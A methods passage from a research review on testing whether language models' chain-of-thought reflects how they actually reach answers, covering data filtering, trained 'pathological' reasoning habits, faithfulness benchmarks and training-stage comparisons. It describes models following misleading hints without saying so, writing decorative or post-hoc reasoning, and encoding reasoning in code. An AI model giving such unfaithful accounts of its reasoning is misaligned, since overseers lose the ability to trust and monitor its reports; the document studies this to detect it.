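Many studies keep only chains that end in a correct answer, which can remove the cases where a misleading cue worked. On the hard problems before reinforcement learning, for example, the cue raised the decorative share of steps from 20% to 50%. Suppose the model followed the cue to a wrong answer in half the chains, where 80% of steps were decorative, and resisted it in the other half, where 20% were. Researchers who dropped the wrong answers would then measure 20% both with and without the cue, and miss the 30-point increase.

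It is safer to choose problems using separate attempts without the cue, then keep every chain written with the cue. Dhoot and colleagues did something similar, using only questions that a model had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. Without this filter, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed complex hints about twice as often but simple hints at nearly the same rate, which changed the apparent difference between the two kinds of hint. The model probably followed some of the complex hints because it couldn't answer the question.

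Keeping only correct chains also means researchers can only test replacing right steps with wrong ones. Somov and colleagues tried edits in both directions, and most models were more likely to follow an edit that made a correct checklist wrong than one that corrected a wrong checklist. Experiments with correct chains alone may therefore overstate how much models rely on their written steps in general.

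Some researchers keep only problems where reasoning improves the answer. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out that this filter makes purely post-hoc reasoning less likely but doesn't prove that the model uses only what it wrote. The filter also removes easy problems, so it can hide an effect of difficulty, as in the study of the commitment boundary.

Rules about length can also change the mix of problems. For their distilled R1 model, Jia and Mu kept only solutions with at least four steps after the thinking section. They suspect that this left out many of the easier multiple-choice questions, which might partly explain why errors spread less often on general knowledge than on school word problems. A cue can also reduce the number of usable chains. Llama-3-8B often wrote empty or broken reasoning after a hint, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*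 excluded these chains from one of its tests. A study should report how many chains it excludes from each condition.

Multiple-choice questions let a model guess or use the options as clues. One model in Dhoot's experiments chose B partly because all the options were between 98% and 99.5%. The format may also affect measurements from activations. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) measured how often a model's activations and its text agreed on whether it had reached the answer. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the nine models' scores were all either about 90% or below 26%. Qwen2.5 scored 90% at 7 billion parameters, 19% at 14 billion and 90% at 32 billion. This pattern looks more like a problem with reading the answer letter than a real difference between the models. Asking some of the questions without options would help check this.

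A model may also remember the answers to familiar benchmark questions. To check for this, researchers can change the numbers or names in a question and measure direct accuracy again. If accuracy drops sharply, the model probably recalled the original answer, so the original question is weak evidence of how the model handles that kind of calculation.

### Tasks with known steps and models with known habits

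In synthetic tasks, a model can't answer from memory, and researchers can work out what should follow from an edit. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane wrote 250 lookup problems containing 1,000 lookups in total, and made an altered version for each lookup. A program then derived the answers from the text and confirmed all 1,000 altered versions.

Knowing which steps a task requires doesn't tell us which steps a model needs to write, since it might do some of them in its activations. In the fact-checking task used by Somov and colleagues, for example, the written checklist fully determines the right answer, yet the twelve models averaged 82% accuracy without writing it. These tests take fairly little compute. Each model gives two responses per example, one original and one after the edit, so 3,451 examples and twelve models require about 83,000 responses.

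Other researchers train models to have a known reasoning habit and then check whether a test detects it. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) does this with three versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model. One learned to write reasoning for an answer given in the prompt, another to write about an unrelated task before giving the right answer, and the third to write its reasoning in code. Each training set contained 5,000 examples.

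They then tested four checkpoints of each version by removing, rewording or replacing the reasoning. Each test mostly picked out the habit it was meant to detect, although some signals weakened later in training. The tests need only the probability of the original answer before and after the change, so they are inexpensive. If *p* is that probability with the reasoning and *q* the probability without it, their measure of necessity is:

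(log *p* − log *q*) / −(log *p* + log *q*)

The score is 0 if removing the reasoning makes no difference and approaches 1 as *q* approaches zero. But it can be misleadingly high when the model is confident with or without the reasoning. If *p* is 0.999 and *q* is 0.99, the score is 0.82, although removing the reasoning lowers the probability by less than one percentage point. Researchers comparing easy and hard problems with this measure could therefore mistake a tiny change on an easy problem for strong reliance on the reasoning.

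The training also doesn't guarantee how a model reaches its answer. A model given the answer in its prompt can ignore its reasoning, but it might still read both the answer and the reasoning. When Liu and colleagues removed that model's reasoning, they left the answer in the prompt. The result shows that the test can detect an answer supplied by the user, but an answer the model has worked out in its activations may be harder to detect.

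### Benchmarks for the tests themselves

A few benchmarks measure how well the tests work. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) gave versions of a model different invented facts so that they would reach the same answer for different reasons. When asked whether Rihanna is a singer, one version should answer no because she is a researcher, and another because she is a lawyer. A good test gives a higher score to the explanation that matches the version being tested.

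Of the tests evaluated on the benchmark, only rewording the explanation scored above 50% on all four tasks with both models, and its score was statistically significantly above 50% in only five of those eight cases. On the task that required several steps of reasoning, no test did significantly better than 50%. On one fact-checking task, forced answering picked the matching explanation 75% of the time when it used changes in probability, but only 3% of the time when it recorded just whether the answer changed. The benchmark counts a tie as a failure, and a test with only two possible results produces many ties, so the 3% doesn't mean that the test usually picked the wrong explanation. The gap is still a good reason to record probabilities where they are available.

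The benchmark also has weaknesses. In the analogies task, the models assigned a higher probability to the supposedly matching explanation less than half the time, so the invented facts may not have changed their reasoning as intended. The researchers also constructed the explanations used in the main results, and a test could perform differently on a model's own chain of thought.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compares test results with labels of which chains are faithful. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On logic questions, kappa for four models was between −0.08 and 0.15 for deleting steps and between 0.06 and 0.30 for inserting mistakes. Agreement was poor, but a decorative step can be faithful, so a test could measure causal weight correctly and still disagree with the labels. *C2-Faith* (2026) plants errors at known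 steps and checks whether language-model judges can find them. This is useful for choosing a judge, but it doesn't show whether a model relied on the steps it wrote.

### Comparing training stages

Open models with published checkpoints let researchers compare stages of training within one model family. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) is a good example of this design, although it studies a different behaviour: whether models seek things like power or resources as a means to other goals. It tests 16 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think, 13 of them from partway through reinforcement learning, on the same 76 tasks with the same scoring. With this many checkpoints, researchers can distinguish a steady trend from a difference between two particular versions.

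Dhoot and colleagues studied hints in four OLMo-3 checkpoints, with 20 attempts at each of 100 questions. The table shows how much more often a model chose the hinted wrong answer than it would have without the hint.

| Stage | Answering immediately | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30 points | 19 points |
| Preference training | 9 points | 11 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 19 points | 7 points |

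Reasoning reduced the hint's influence after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning, but not after preference training. The fourth checkpoint, from before any of these stages, was hard to compare with the others because it needed a different style of prompt. It also sometimes copied the hinted answer without writing reasoning, or wrote the reasoning after its answer.

Each stage also builds on the ones before it and uses different data, so these comparisons don't isolate a training method. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) makes this point about its own comparison of stages. It also follows a single run of reinforcement learning on code, where the method stays the same. Over 2,400 steps, the model's accuracy on a recall task fell from 59% to 51%, but there was no trend in how well a probe could read the information from its activations.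 A change in what a model writes or answers may therefore not reflect a change in what its activations contain.

The same questions may become easier for the model during training. Dhoot's group needed questions that even the earliest checkpoint could answer, so many were probably easy for the later ones. Testing every checkpoint on the same questions measures the total effect of training, including any effect of greater ability. To test whether training changes the use of written steps at a given difficulty, researchers would need to choose questions with similar direct accuracy at each checkpoint.

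When checkpoints aren't available, researchers can compare models that share a starting point. Li and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with versions distilled from R1. In the distilled versions, agreement between activations and text was almost the same at 7 billion parameters, 6 points higher at 14 billion and 11 points lower at 32 billion. Testing only one size could therefore have shown no effect, an improvement or a decline. Agreement varied more across benchmarks, with averages from 27% to 78%. The whole study took about 200 GPU hours.

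Results from one model family may not hold for others. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that OLMo 3's explanations became more useful for predicting its behaviour during the later stages of training. But several of these studies use OLMo 3, so even if their results agreed, they would mostly be evidence about how its developers trained it.

### Searching over prompts

Researchers can automate the search for features of a prompt that influence a model's decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) did this for decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. For each kind of decision, a language model read 30 examples and suggested features that might influence the outcome. Another model wrote pairs of applications that differed in one feature, such as a sentence about the applicant's religion. The researchers then counted how often the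 decision changed in each direction and checked whether the model making the decisions gave the feature as a reason.

Testing many features will produce some apparent effects by chance. The researchers therefore divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of features. With 100 features, each would need a *p*-value below 0.0005. They also tested the features in stages and stopped early when the evidence was already strong or a clear result had become very unlikely. This cut the cost by about a third.

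The search across seven models made 3.9 million requests and cost about $5,043. It found 52 influences that the models rarely gave as reasons, at about $97 each, but only 67% of these had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. This is hard to reconcile with the strict threshold unless the intervals don't account for the pairing of the applications, so the findings need confirming on new examples.

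The researchers searched for influences missing from the reasoning, but the same method could search for decorative steps if the outcome measured were the decorative share instead of the decision. This would require many more model calls. The original search collected about 2.3 million responses to altered applications, and testing just one step in each with four forced answers would add about 9 million calls. The search would also be limited to features that the first language model generated and that can vary in a prompt, so it couldn't detect an effect of training.

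### Predicting results before measuring them

Once a search has found a condition, researchers should predict its effect on tasks and models they haven't tested. The effects that stand out in a large search are often overestimates, because they stand out partly by chance.

In the worked design, the decorative share on hard problems after reinforcement learning was 24% without a cue and 42% with one. After measuring which problems are hard for a new model family, the researchers could predict that it will show the same shares. They could compare this with a simpler prediction that ignores the cue and uses the average, 33%, in both cases. If the actual shares turned out to be 28% and 44%, the first prediction would be off by 4 and 2 points and the simpler one by 5 and 11, so taking the cue into account would have improved the prediction.

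The new problems should include different kinds of task, since more questions from the same benchmark mainly test whether the result holds on that benchmark. The models should also come from different families. With 200 problems per cell, researchers can measure an effect precisely in each of three model families, but they have only three data points for judging how much it varies between families.
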